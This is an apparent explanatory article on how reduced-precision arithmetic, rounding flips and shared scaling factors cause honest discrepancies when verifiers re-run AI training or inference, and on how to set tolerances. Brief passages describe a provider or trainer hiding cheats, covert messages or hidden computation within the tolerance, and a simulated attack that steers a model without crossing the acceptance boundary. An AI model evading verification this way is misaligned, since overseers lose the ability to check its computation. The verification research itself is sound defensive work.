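# Reduced-precision formats, stochastic rounding and honest numerical discrepancy in checking AI computations

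## Why two honest runs of the same model disagree, and what a tolerance is for

One way to check an AI developer's or provider's computation is to run it again and compare the results. The party that re-runs it is the verifier. The party being checked is the trainer if the computation trained a model, or the provider if it was inference, meaning the use of a finished model to answer requests. But two parties who both run the agreed computation faithfully seldom get exactly the same numbers. The difference between their results is the honest discrepancy, and a verifier has to allow for it without also allowing cheating.

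### Who checks whom

Companies that lack the chips to train a large model can pay a training service to do it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe an education start-up that hires one to adapt a language model to its own data. The service could add poisoned examples, plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or save money by training for less time than it promised. Under their scheme, the client asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the results differ, the auditor and the service search for the point where the two runs diverged, and a judge with little computing power needs to check only that part. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, add less drastic shortcuts, such as skipping part of the data in each batch, reusing stale updates, or training at a lower numerical precision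 than the contract declares.

Customers who use a model through a provider's servers have a similar worry, because they cannot see which model answered them. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider under cost pressure can swap in a smaller model or quantize the agreed one, storing its numbers in fewer bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats serving a 4-bit model in place of a 16-bit one as the cheat on precision that matters most for cost. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also includes overbilling for tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. A provider may want the same checks for its own quality control, since faults can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's inference service that kept the most likely tokens from appearing and went unnoticed for weeks.

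The third setting is a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that an inspector re-run randomly chosen pieces of a country's declared AI work, either a stretch of training between two saved copies of the model or a sample of prompts. The inspector would then check whether the declared results are "approximately reproducible". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would place the re-run in a data centre that both sides trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how the two countries might cooperate on verification. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes the pilot re-running system it is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware firm with an interest in the method's success. It thinks an inspector might test, for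 example, claims that certain chips do only inference or that the model in use passed agreed evaluations.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of a sum

Neural networks mostly compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a significand that holds its digits. The significand has a fixed length, so the computer must round almost every result to a value that the format can hold. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a toy format of three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which this format rounds to 1250. Among real formats, the 32-bit FP32 stores 23 binary digits of the significand, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, stores seven.

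In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so the two results often differ, and the addition is called non-associative. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. The exact sum is 1.0043.

| Order of addition | First partial sum | Result in bfloat16 | Distance from the exact sum |
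|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | about 0.0043 | 1.0078125 | about 0.0035 |
| (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0043 |

Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0078125 apart, so adding less than half that gap to 1 just gives 1. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time therefore leaves the total at 1. Adding them to each other first gives slightly more than half the gap, which is enough to round the total up to the next value. In FP32 both orders give the same result here, because the gaps are much smaller. But when Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the final digits in both formats.

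A model mostly multiplies matrices, and each entry of the output is a sum of many products, often thousands. These products can be added in an enormous number of orders. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them up after each of 10,000 shuffles, and got 102 different totals.

### What changes the order

The order in which a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) adds numbers usually changes because the surrounding conditions change. Another common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable moments and add their contributions in whatever order they arrive. That is true of some operations, but not of the ordinary computation of a language model's output. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, every repetition gave the same bits.

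The type of GPU can change the result because chips differ in the number and design of their arithmetic units. The kernel, the small program that carries out one operation, can change it too. Libraries hold many kernels for matrix multiplication and choose among them according to the chip and the size of the matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32 on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, the L40S and the H100, using the standard library. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three. When the results from two chips differed, they differed in 88 to 99% of the output's entries, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

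Batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, also affects how a kernel divides its sums. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the customer cannot know. The last common cause is the parallel layout, the way a model is spread over several GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the work of each layer, among the sources of disagreement. Placing whole layers on different chips appears harmless. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) spread a model over one, two and four GPUs this way, and the results did not change because the chips only pass finished numbers along.

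The same causes affect training, where each update starts from the result of the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version and random seed and turned on the library's deterministic settings, but the weights (the numbers a model learns) still diverged across three types of GPU.

A verifier should also rule out causes unrelated to arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template of one Llama model inserts the current date, so runs on different days received different inputs. The resulting disagreement looked just like a hardware effect until the researchers held the date constant.

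### Tolerance, false alarms and misses

Since honest results differ, the verifier needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will accept as honest. Verifiers generally set it by running the agreed computation on several trusted machines, measuring how much the results differ, and choosing a value near the largest difference they observe. Karvonen and colleagues treat verification as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the provider followed the specification and the differences are benign numerical noise, or the provider departed from it, for instance by using other weights or a coarser format.

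A tolerance can cause a false alarm, which accuses an honest party, or a miss, which lets a dishonest one through. Loosening it reduces false alarms but increases misses, so either rate alone is a poor measure of a test. *API-TAIL* (2026), which audits providers from their text alone, points out that a test that never flags anyone has no false alarms. When *API-TAIL* calibrated two earlier methods to accept a wide range of legitimate set-ups, neither detected a provider that answered a tenth of 200 short requests with a cheaper model.

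The tolerance must be much wider when the verifier knows little about the provider's equipment. Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different GPUs and layouts. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the pooled range was wide enough to hide a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When the verifier used the same set-up as the provider, the test reliably detected the change within a few thousand tokens.

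Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if the verifier checks many records. Cankaya calculates that a verifier who samples 3,200 records has about a 96% chance of including at least one false record when one in a thousand is false. The sample would contain about three false records. If each comparison also had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 32 honest records would fail too, and the verifier could not tell them from the false ones. This is one reason to pool evidence from many tokens or records before accusing anybody. Cankaya goes further and seeks bit-exact agreement, which needs no tolerance.

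A cheat may also know the tolerance and stay inside it. Cankaya worries about a party that complies only when detection is likely, and that might use the unexplained part of the numbers to smuggle out messages or hide extra computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protocol for verifying training, therefore keeps a separate account of the deviations that its tolerance lets through. To test how much damage such deviations can do, Su and colleagues simulated a trainer who knew the acceptance rule and pushed the model towards chosen behaviour without crossing the boundary. The attack failed against their boundary in every setting they tried, although it beat each of three earlier methods at least once. Their boundary also rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results when the training configuration stayed fixed.

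### Where the comparison takes place

An end-to-end check compares only final outputs or final weights, after all the intermediate differences have built up. For text, such a check can fail badly. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same question, both set to pick the most likely word at each step. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The runs therefore produced different words at that point, and every later word depended on different preceding text. Comparing the finished answers would have revealed almost nothing about whether both parties were honest.

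An operation-level check compares the two sides' outputs for a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, starting from agreed inputs. Differences from earlier operations cannot carry over, so the tolerance can be much smaller. Yao and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each operation, based on measurements from four types of GPU. For language models, these tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical worst case. If the parties disagree about a whole run, a step-by-step procedure narrows the dispute to one operation.

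Some schemes fall in between and re-run only a section of the computation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the client re-runs one block using values recorded at its edges, while Su and colleagues replay the training between two saved points. Longer intervals between saved points require less storage, but Su and colleagues warn that they may need a looser tolerance.

### Rounding error is not honest discrepancy

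Rounding error is the distance between a computed value and the exact one, while honest discrepancy is the distance between two parties' computed values. A format with large rounding errors therefore doesn't necessarily need a large tolerance. If both parties add Yuan and colleagues' three numbers in the order of the table's lower row, both get 1.0, which is wrong by 0.0043, but the discrepancy between them is zero.

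Whole models behave the same way. Cankaya repeated inference runs with the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and parallel layout held fixed, and the results were identical to the last bit, even for a model whose weights were compressed to 4 bits with AWQ. The exceptions came from certain kernels for integer-quantized weights that add numbers in the order they arrive, and switching to a different kernel fixed the problem for one such model. By contrast, Cooper and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in FP32, which has far smaller rounding errors, and most of the entries differed across GPUs. A coarse format widens the tolerance only when something else differs between the runs. Two nearly equal values can then round to different values in the format, which turns a tiny difference into a whole step.

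Re-running a computation can also expose a lower-precision format that the provider did not declare. If the provider secretly uses 4-bit weights and the verifier uses the agreed bfloat16, only the provider's results contain the 4-bit rounding error, which adds to the discrepancy between the two. In Cankaya's measurements, changing the number format generally moved the results more than changing the GPU or batch size did.

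Verifiers might keep honest discrepancy small by demanding two things of trainers and providers. The first is a committed seed for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Two parties who draw different random numbers will round differently even on identical machines. If the trainer fixes the random number generator's starting value before the run and publishes a cryptographic hash that commits the trainer to it, the verifier can later replay the same draws. The second is higher precision in the accumulator, the register in which a chip sums the products of a matrix multiplication. This rounds the sums more finely, so the order of addition matters less. Whether either demand is justified depends on how much honest discrepancy it removes in practice and whether a verifier could catch the same cheats without it.

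## How rounding to a coarse format turns small differences into rare large ones

When two honest runs add the same products in different orders, their totals typically differ by a few millionths. A model running in bfloat16 then rounds each total to the nearest bfloat16 value before the next operation uses it. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are up to 0.8% apart, so the two totals usually round to the same value and the difference disappears. In the few remaining cases, they round to neighbouring values, and the difference grows to the full gap between those values.

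### Six formats and their steps

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²³ (0.00000012) |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹⁰ (0.00098) |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁷ (0.0078) |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2⁻³ (0.125) |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻² (0.25) |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2⁻¹ (0.5) |

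The names of the 8-bit and 4-bit formats give their exponent and significand bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three significand bits. Exponent bits set a format's range, and significand bits set its step. bfloat16 covers almost the same range as FP32, but its step is eight times that of FP16. Too small a range can make a format unusable. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the language model Gemma-3-4B in FP16, and its internal values exceeded 65,504, the largest finite value in that format. As a result, 80% of the arrays saved from those runs contained no valid numbers.

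The gap between neighbouring values doubles each time the magnitude passes a power of two. In bfloat16 it is 1/128 between 1 and 2, 1/64 between 2 and 4, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. The gap stays between 0.39% and 0.78% of the value. In E4M3 it is between 6.25% and 12.5%, except near zero. E2M1 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The narrow formats therefore need a scaling factor to bring the data into range, and the next section covers how that factor affects honest discrepancy.

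Round-to-nearest changes a number by at most half the gap between adjacent values in the format. For numbers just above 1, *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) gives this limit as 2⁻¹¹ for FP16, 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16 and 2⁻⁴ for E4M3.

In a matrix multiplication, a GPU usually sums the products of bfloat16 numbers in a higher-precision FP32 accumulator and rounds to bfloat16 only when it writes the result to memory. Cankaya had to reproduce this rounding in a software emulator to match the chips' results bit for bit. When Yao and colleagues kept everything in FP32, the average difference between GPUs was typically between one millionth and ten millionths per operation. A difference of 2⁻²⁰, just under one millionth, is therefore a reasonable example.

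### What one rounding does to a small difference

Suppose two honest runs compute the same matrix entry and get x and x + d, where d is smaller than the step s. Round-to-nearest sends each number to the closest value in the format, so the result changes only at the midpoints between neighbouring values. If no midpoint lies between x and x + d, both runs round to the same value and the difference disappears. Otherwise there is a rounding flip, in which one run rounds down, the other rounds up, and the results end up a whole step apart.

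The midpoints are s apart. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between two midpoints, the interval from x to x + d contains a midpoint with probability d/s.

| | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values that differ | all | d/s |
| Mean absolute difference | d | s × (d/s) = d |
| Mean square difference | d² | s² × (d/s) = s·d |
| Root-mean-square difference | d | √(s·d) |
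| Largest difference | d | s |

A single rounding changes the distribution of the honest discrepancy but not the mean absolute difference, because the flips are rarer in exactly the proportion by which they are larger. A measure that squares the differences does rise, because squaring gives more weight to the large ones.

Jacques (2013), in *A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma*, treats rounding as a version of Buffon's needle, a puzzle about the chance that a needle dropped on a boarded floor will cross a joint. The two unrounded values are the ends of the needle, and the midpoints are the joints. A needle shorter than a board's width crosses either one joint or none, so the number of crossings has the same mean as its square and every higher power. Multiplying that mean by the matching power of s gives the last column of the table. For a longer needle, the average number of crossings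 is still proportional to its length. For example, two values 2.3 steps apart round to values two steps apart 70% of the time and three steps apart 30% of the time, which averages 2.3.

Srivastava and colleagues give an example of a flip using the sum of 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2, which is very close to 23.3828125, the midpoint between the neighbouring FP16 values 23.375 and 23.390625. Adding the three numbers in FP32 in two different orders gives totals about 0.000002 apart. One total is just above the midpoint and rounds up, while the other is exactly on the midpoint, so the tie-breaking rule rounds it down. The FP16 results are 0.015625 apart, 8,192 times the original difference.

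With d = 2⁻²⁰ and values between 1 and 2, the formula gives these results:

| Format | Values that flip | Size of each flip | Mean difference | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.00000095 | 0.000031 |
| bfloat16 | 1 in 8,192 | 0.0078 | 0.00000095 | 0.000086 |
| E4M3 | 1 in 131,072 | 0.125 | 0.00000095 | 0.00035 |
| E5M2 | 1 in 262,144 | 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 0.00049 |
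| E2M1 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 0.00069 |

Moving from bfloat16 to E4M3 makes flips 16 times rarer and 16 times larger, so the root-mean-square difference is four times larger. FP32 is not in the table because its step is smaller than d, so the two runs remain about eight FP32 steps apart.

The assumption that values fall at random positions between midpoints is least reliable for FP4, where one step covers a large part of the range. Values may then cluster near a midpoint or far from all of them. The flip rate is still proportional to d, but the constant of proportionality depends on how many values lie near the midpoints. Values beyond the format's largest value usually become that value in both runs, so small differences between the runs vanish.

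Srivastava and colleagues also counted flips. They trained in 64-bit arithmetic on different GPUs, rounded each layer's output to 32 bits or fewer, and had the auditor copy the trainer's choice whenever the two would have rounded differently, which kept earlier flips from affecting later counts. Each bit removed doubles the gap between representable values and should halve the flips. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the average fell from 25 flips per training step at 32 bits to 12 at 31 bits, 5 at 30 and just under 4 at 29, which is close to the prediction. They saw none at 28 bits or fewer, although halving would predict about two at 28 bits and one at 27. The counts for the language model GPT-2 were smaller and more erratic, but they also fell to zero.

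At 32 bits, at most 9 in 100 million of the logged values flipped. The two training runs still drifted apart when the auditor rounded in the same way but didn't copy the trainer's rounding choices. Such rare flips can matter because later operations spread them.

### How flips spread through a model

If two honest runs round 1 in 8,192 entries differently, a bfloat16 vector of 8,192 entries will differ in one entry on average. The next matrix multiplication computes every output as a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a difference in one entry slightly changes every output. If the layer keeps its values at about the same overall size, the root-mean-square difference also stays about the same, but the difference is now spread over all the entries.

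The next rounding also acts on a full vector of small differences, but these are larger, with a root mean square of √(s·d) instead of d. Let r be the root-mean-square difference divided by the step s. After a rounding, the mean square is s times the average absolute difference before rounding, so r becomes roughly √r. The exact factor depends on how the differences are distributed. For a bell curve, the average absolute difference is about 0.8 times the root mean square, so r becomes about √(0.8r).

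Because r is below 1, taking its square root makes it larger, and repeating this quickly brings it close to 1. For d = 2⁻²⁰ in bfloat16, r is 0.00012 before the first rounding.

| After rounding number | Entries that differ | Root-mean-square difference, in steps | Added to the mean square by this rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012% | 0.011 | 0.0001 s² |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.09 | 0.009 s² |
| 3 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.07 s² |
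| 4 | 22% | 0.47 | 0.14 s² |
| 5 | 37% | 0.62 | 0.165 s² |

The last column levels off at s²/6, the value expected if the two runs' rounding errors are independent. Each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, so its mean square is s²/12, and the mean square of the difference between two independent errors is twice that. By the fourth or fifth rounding, then, the two runs' new rounding errors are almost independent. From then on each rounding adds about s²/6 to the mean square difference between the runs, and the root-mean-square difference grows with the square root of the number of roundings. By this point the average size of the honest discrepancy has also changed, and it depends on the format's step.

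The size of the original difference hardly affects how far apart the runs end up. If the accumulators agreed a thousand times more closely, the runs would need only about one more rounding to diverge as far. An operation-level check would show a thousand times fewer flips, but the discrepancy in an end-to-end check would barely shrink unless the accumulators agreed exactly, leaving no difference to spread.

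This simplified cascade assumes that each layer preserves the size of its values, that the differences reaching an output have random signs, and that every value lands at a random position between midpoints. It also leaves out the residual connections in real language models, which add each block's input back to its output.

### Comparing the cascade with measurements

FP16 and bfloat16 offer a good test because bfloat16's steps are eight times as large as FP16's. After a single rounding, the root-mean-square difference in bfloat16 should be √8, or about 2.8, times that in FP16. After many roundings, the ratio should reach 8.

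*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared the results of multiplying an input alone and as part of a batch. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.00117 in bfloat16 and 0.00053 in FP16, a ratio of 2.2. Khatri measured the same kind of change in whole models, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. The bfloat16 difference was 7.8 times the FP16 difference for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.7 times for Qwen3-8B. The ratio is therefore close to the one-rounding prediction for a single multiplication and to the many-roundings prediction for a full model.

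Khatri's results also suggest that different batch sizes produce nearly unrelated rounding errors. In all 224 comparisons outside FP32, the distances between batch sizes 4 and 8, 8 and 16, and 4 and 16 were about equal. If a larger batch pushed the values steadily in one direction, the distance between 4 and 16 would be the sum of the other two.

The rounding errors of two bfloat16 runs aren't completely independent, though. If they were, the runs should be about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from a nearly exact run. For Gemma-3-4B, two bfloat16 runs with different batch sizes differed by 0.49%, while FP32 and bfloat16 runs differed by 0.44%. The ratio is only 1.1, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between the two bfloat16 runs' errors. The ratios for Llama and Qwen were 1.3 and 1.2, but their FP32 runs also used a different GPU.

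*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise* likewise found correlated, batch-dependent noise, which counts against the assumption that the signs are random. Correlated differences could reinforce or cancel each other in the next sum more than the cascade allows for.

Treating rounding errors as independent overestimates how much the discrepancy grows with depth. In bfloat16, independent errors from one rounding put two runs about a quarter of a percent apart. Cankaya's emulator rounds roughly a dozen times in succession within each block, so a 32-block model has nearly 400 roundings. Independent errors grow with the square root of the number of roundings, so the difference would be about 20 times larger, or 5%. Khatri measured 1.3% for Llama and 1.0% for Qwen in the hidden state, the vector of numbers that a model passes from one block to the next. Only 20 or 30 independent roundings would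 produce differences of that size. Cankaya found differences of 1 to 5% between two versions of Nvidia's software, but does not give the number format used for that comparison.

Residual connections probably explain much of the gap. They carry a running total through the model, and each block adds to it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* illustrates the effect.

That 2026 paper compared bfloat16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, a 22-layer model. The absolute distance between the hidden states grew more than 400-fold from the first layer to the last. But the hidden state grew nearly as fast, so the relative difference started at 0.39% and stayed below 1.3%. As the hidden state grows, errors from early layers become a smaller share of it. Khatri saw similarly slow growth, with the deeper blocks only 1.6 times as noisy as the third block.

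Cankaya compared two kernel libraries at a single residual connection, using an H100 and a 256-token input. The libraries produced different bfloat16 values in 0.47% of the outputs of one multiplication, but after the model added those outputs to the running total, only 0.09% of the entries differed. The d/s rule explains this drop if the totals were larger numbers, with steps about five times as wide. In that case, most of the differences rounded away, and the rest grew to the size of one wider step.

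The same test gave very different results on an L40, where the libraries disagreed in 37% of the outputs after the first multiplication and 71% after the second. The residual connection then reduced the share to 42%. By the d/s rule, a rate of 37% after one rounding means that the unrounded totals were about a third of a bfloat16 step apart. Reordering an FP32 sum would rarely produce a difference that large. One of the libraries may have rounded partial sums to bfloat16 before combining them, but Cankaya does not identify the cause.

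Where a kernel rounds can matter more than the order in which it adds. Wu and Xu compared two ways of computing attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. One method rounds the intermediate matrix to the working format, and the other keeps it in FP32. With the whole model in FP32, the two methods agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit (the score a model gives a possible next token). In bfloat16, the largest logit difference per prompt averaged 2.08. Changing the batch size from 1 to 50 in bfloat16 produced an average of only 0.28.

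### Means, percentiles and maxima

In an operation-level check, nearly all honest differences after coarse rounding are zero, and a few are a whole rounding step. How well a tolerance works for such differences depends on which statistic it limits.

The mean absolute difference has the same size in every format, but it is harder to measure in coarser ones. When d is 2⁻²⁰, a tensor (an array of numbers) with about a million entries would have around 128 flips in bfloat16, and chance would typically move that count by 11, or 9%. In E4M3 it would have about eight flips, and chance would typically move the count by three, or 35%. A tolerance on the mean therefore has to be wider in E4M3, unless the mean is taken over more data. Jacques proves a related result for vectors that pass through random projections before rounding. The error that rounding adds to the mean absolute difference shrinks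 with the square root of the number of projections, while the error it adds to the mean squared difference shrinks more slowly.

Percentiles can miss the flips. Yao and colleagues measure differences at a series of percentiles ending in the 95th, the 99th and the maximum, then multiply the largest honest values by three to set the limits. That suits FP32, the only format they tested, where most entries differ a little. But in Cankaya's H100 example, where 0.47% of the entries differed, every percentile up to the 99th would be zero, and so would the limits at those percentiles. An honest run with slightly more than 1% of flips would then fail at the 99th percentile. A cheat could change almost 1% of the entries by more than a step, because only the much looser limit on the maximum would apply to them.

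The maximum difference is a poor guide by itself, because a single flip in an honest computation raises it to a full step, and a provider who moved every entry by one step would get the same maximum. Counting the flips would distinguish the two cases.

A verifier who keeps its own unrounded totals can be stricter still, since an honest flip happens only near a midpoint between two adjacent bfloat16 values. If honest accumulators never differ by more than 2⁻¹⁸, about 1 in 1,024 totals between 1 and 2 is close enough to a midpoint to flip. A whole-step difference anywhere else must have another cause. Srivastava and colleagues use the same fact to have the auditor copy the trainer's rounding only for values near a midpoint.

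By the end of a model, the cascade has made most of the zero differences nonzero, and Khatri found that a typical hidden-state entry differed by two to four steps. Extreme values can now also arise when the model adds two numbers that nearly cancel, because a one-step difference in either number can be larger than their sum. One run may even get exactly zero where the other gets a small number, which makes the relative difference enormous.

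In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) measured this across 2,000 prompts by comparing the exponents of the values in the last hidden state. With all 4,096 entries per prompt included, about 16,000 of the 8 million exponents differed by 100 or more. Among the larger half of the entries, only six did. *TOPLOC* therefore compares just the 128 largest values. It limits the number of mismatched exponents and, where the exponents match, the mean and median difference between the significands. For bfloat16, the mean limit is 10 steps and the median limit is 8. In honest runs across different GPUs and parallel layouts, the largest mean was 6.3 steps and the largest median 4.

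## Shared scales and loss scaling: single decisions that move many values at once

Two honest runs that round to bfloat16 round to the same set of values, so each difference in rounding changes a single number. FP8 and FP4 have such a narrow range that software first divides a group of numbers by a shared scale, usually computed from the largest number in the group. If that number differs slightly between two runs, they can end up with different scales and round the whole group to different sets of values.

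### Why narrow formats need scales

FP4's largest value is only 12 times its smallest nonzero one. A model's weights, activations (the intermediate values it computes from an input) and gradients (which determine how training adjusts each weight) span a much wider range. Without a scale, FP4 would round many small numbers to zero and clamp large ones to its maximum of 6. Dividing a group of numbers by a shared scale brings the largest one near the top of the format's range. The chip stores the rounded results with their scale and multiplies by it when it uses them.

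*OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines the microscaling (MX) formats, which Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and four other companies developed as a common standard. Each block of 32 values shares an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two and adds only a quarter of a bit per value. MXFP8 and MXFP4 store the values themselves in FP8 and FP4.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) uses smaller blocks of 16 values, each with a scale in E4M3. An E4M3 scale can be 1.125 or 1.25 as well as 1 or 2, so it fits the block's largest value more closely. But E4M3's range is too small for every block, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole tensor. That scale is the tensor's largest magnitude divided by 6 × 448, where 6 is the largest FP4 value and 448 is the largest E4M3 value. In Nvidia's training recipe, one block scale covers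 a 16 by 16 square of weights, or 256 values.

FP8 training can also use a single FP32 scale per tensor. The method in Nvidia's *FP8 Current Scaling* reads the tensor once to find its largest magnitude and again to scale and round it. The method in Nvidia's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* skips the first read by using the largest magnitudes from earlier steps. A scale can also cover an intermediate number of values. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes scales for each row or for blocks of a size such as 128 by 128 values, and gives DeepSeek-V3 as a model trained with block scales.

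| Method | Values that share a scale | Format of the scale | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8, MXFP4 | 32 | power of two | largest value in the block |
| NVFP4 | 16, plus the whole tensor | E4M3, plus FP32 | largest values in the block and the tensor |
| FP8, current scaling | whole tensor | FP32 | largest value in the tensor |
| FP8, delayed scaling | whole tensor | FP32 | largest value over earlier steps |

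### When the largest value crosses a boundary

The conversion rule in the MX specification takes the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude. It then divides this by the largest power of two in the element format, which is 4 for FP4. If the largest value in an MXFP4 block is 7.99, the scale is 4/4 = 1. If it is 8.01, the scale is 8/4 = 2. Suppose two honest runs fall on either side of this boundary but agree on the rest of the block:

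| Original value | Result with scale 1 | Result with scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.99 in one run, 8.01 in the other | 6 (clamped) | 8 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

With scale 2, the block can no longer represent 0.5 or 1.5, but it gains 8 and 12. Only numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, between 1.25 and 1.75, or above 7 round differently as a result. If the values follow a bell curve, this affects seven or eight of the 31 values that share the block with the largest one. Changes of scale are rare enough to add only a few percent to the mean absolute difference caused by ordinary flips. But they change several values at once, so a tolerance calculated as if flips were independent will be too low for the number that can occur together.

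MXFP8 is much less sensitive to a change in the shared scale. E4M3 keeps roughly the same relative spacing over most of its range, so doubling the scale usually lowers the stored exponent by one and leaves the decoded value the same. Under the specification's rule, the exceptions are values close to the block's maximum, which the smaller scale clamps, and values below about 1/16,000 of the maximum, which fall into E4M3's subnormal range near zero, where the spacing stops shrinking.

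Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026) construct an extreme case in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*. One value in a block is 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, and the rest are zero. The block stores the small value exactly. When another value changes from 0 to 1, the scale grows by a factor of about a million and the small value rounds to zero.

This matters in attention because Nvidia's standard MXFP8 kernel gives 32 consecutive tokens a shared scale for each feature, so a later token can change how the kernel rounds an earlier one. Patel and colleagues compared the next token that Qwen3-4B-Base rated most likely at each position when it processed the full text and when it processed only the text up to that position. With 32,000 tokens of context, the two predictions differed at 0.416% of positions in MXFP8 and 0.015% in bfloat16. A kernel that kept later tokens out of the scales reduced the MXFP8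 figure to 0.021%. A verifier who processes a finished answer in one pass could see the same kind of discrepancy if the provider generated it token by token.

### The parties must agree on the rule

Rouhani and colleagues leave detailed algorithms for computing the scale outside the specification and allow alternatives to its basic rule. *MXNorm* (2026) calls the rounding of scales to powers of two "implementation-defined". Developers have good reasons to depart from the basic rule. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and Layton (2025) used the basic rule to train an 843-million-parameter model, and training either diverged or fell behind bfloat16. They round the scale up so that the largest value never needs clamping. With that change, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matched its bfloat16 counterpart.

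For MXFP4, the basic rule doubles the scale when the largest value reaches a power of two, such as 8, while rounding the scale up doubles it when the largest value passes 6. *MXAttention* (2026) puts the boundary at 7.25. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) rounds up for activations and gradients but sometimes rounds down for weights. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) tries both neighbouring scales and keeps the one with the smaller squared error. Under this rule, a small difference in any of the 32 values can change the scale, even if the largest value matches exactly.

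Two parties who agree only to use "MXFP4" could therefore disagree often. If block maxima are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the basic rule and Nvidia's rounding-up rule give different scales for 42% of MXFP4 blocks and 19% of MXFP8 blocks with E4M3 values. In the MXFP8 case, few of the decoded values change as a result. Verifiers should not widen their tolerance to cover this difference, because naming the rule in the agreement removes it.

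### How often scales change, and by how much

Once the parties use the same rule, their scales differ only if their largest values differ. Finding a maximum involves no rounding, and the order of comparison cannot affect the result, so different GPUs that start with the same tensor find the same maximum. Any difference in scale therefore comes from differences that were already in the data.

Each doubling of the maximum crosses one boundary between power-of-two scales and eight boundaries between E4M3 scales. FP32 scales are so finely spaced that they follow almost any change in the maximum. With maxima again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chances are:

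| Type of scale | Chance of a change if the maxima differ by 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) | Chance if they differ by one bfloat16 step | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of two | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 128 | a factor of 2 |
| E4M3 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 16 | 7 to 12.5% |
| FP32 | almost certain | certain | the same as in the maximum |

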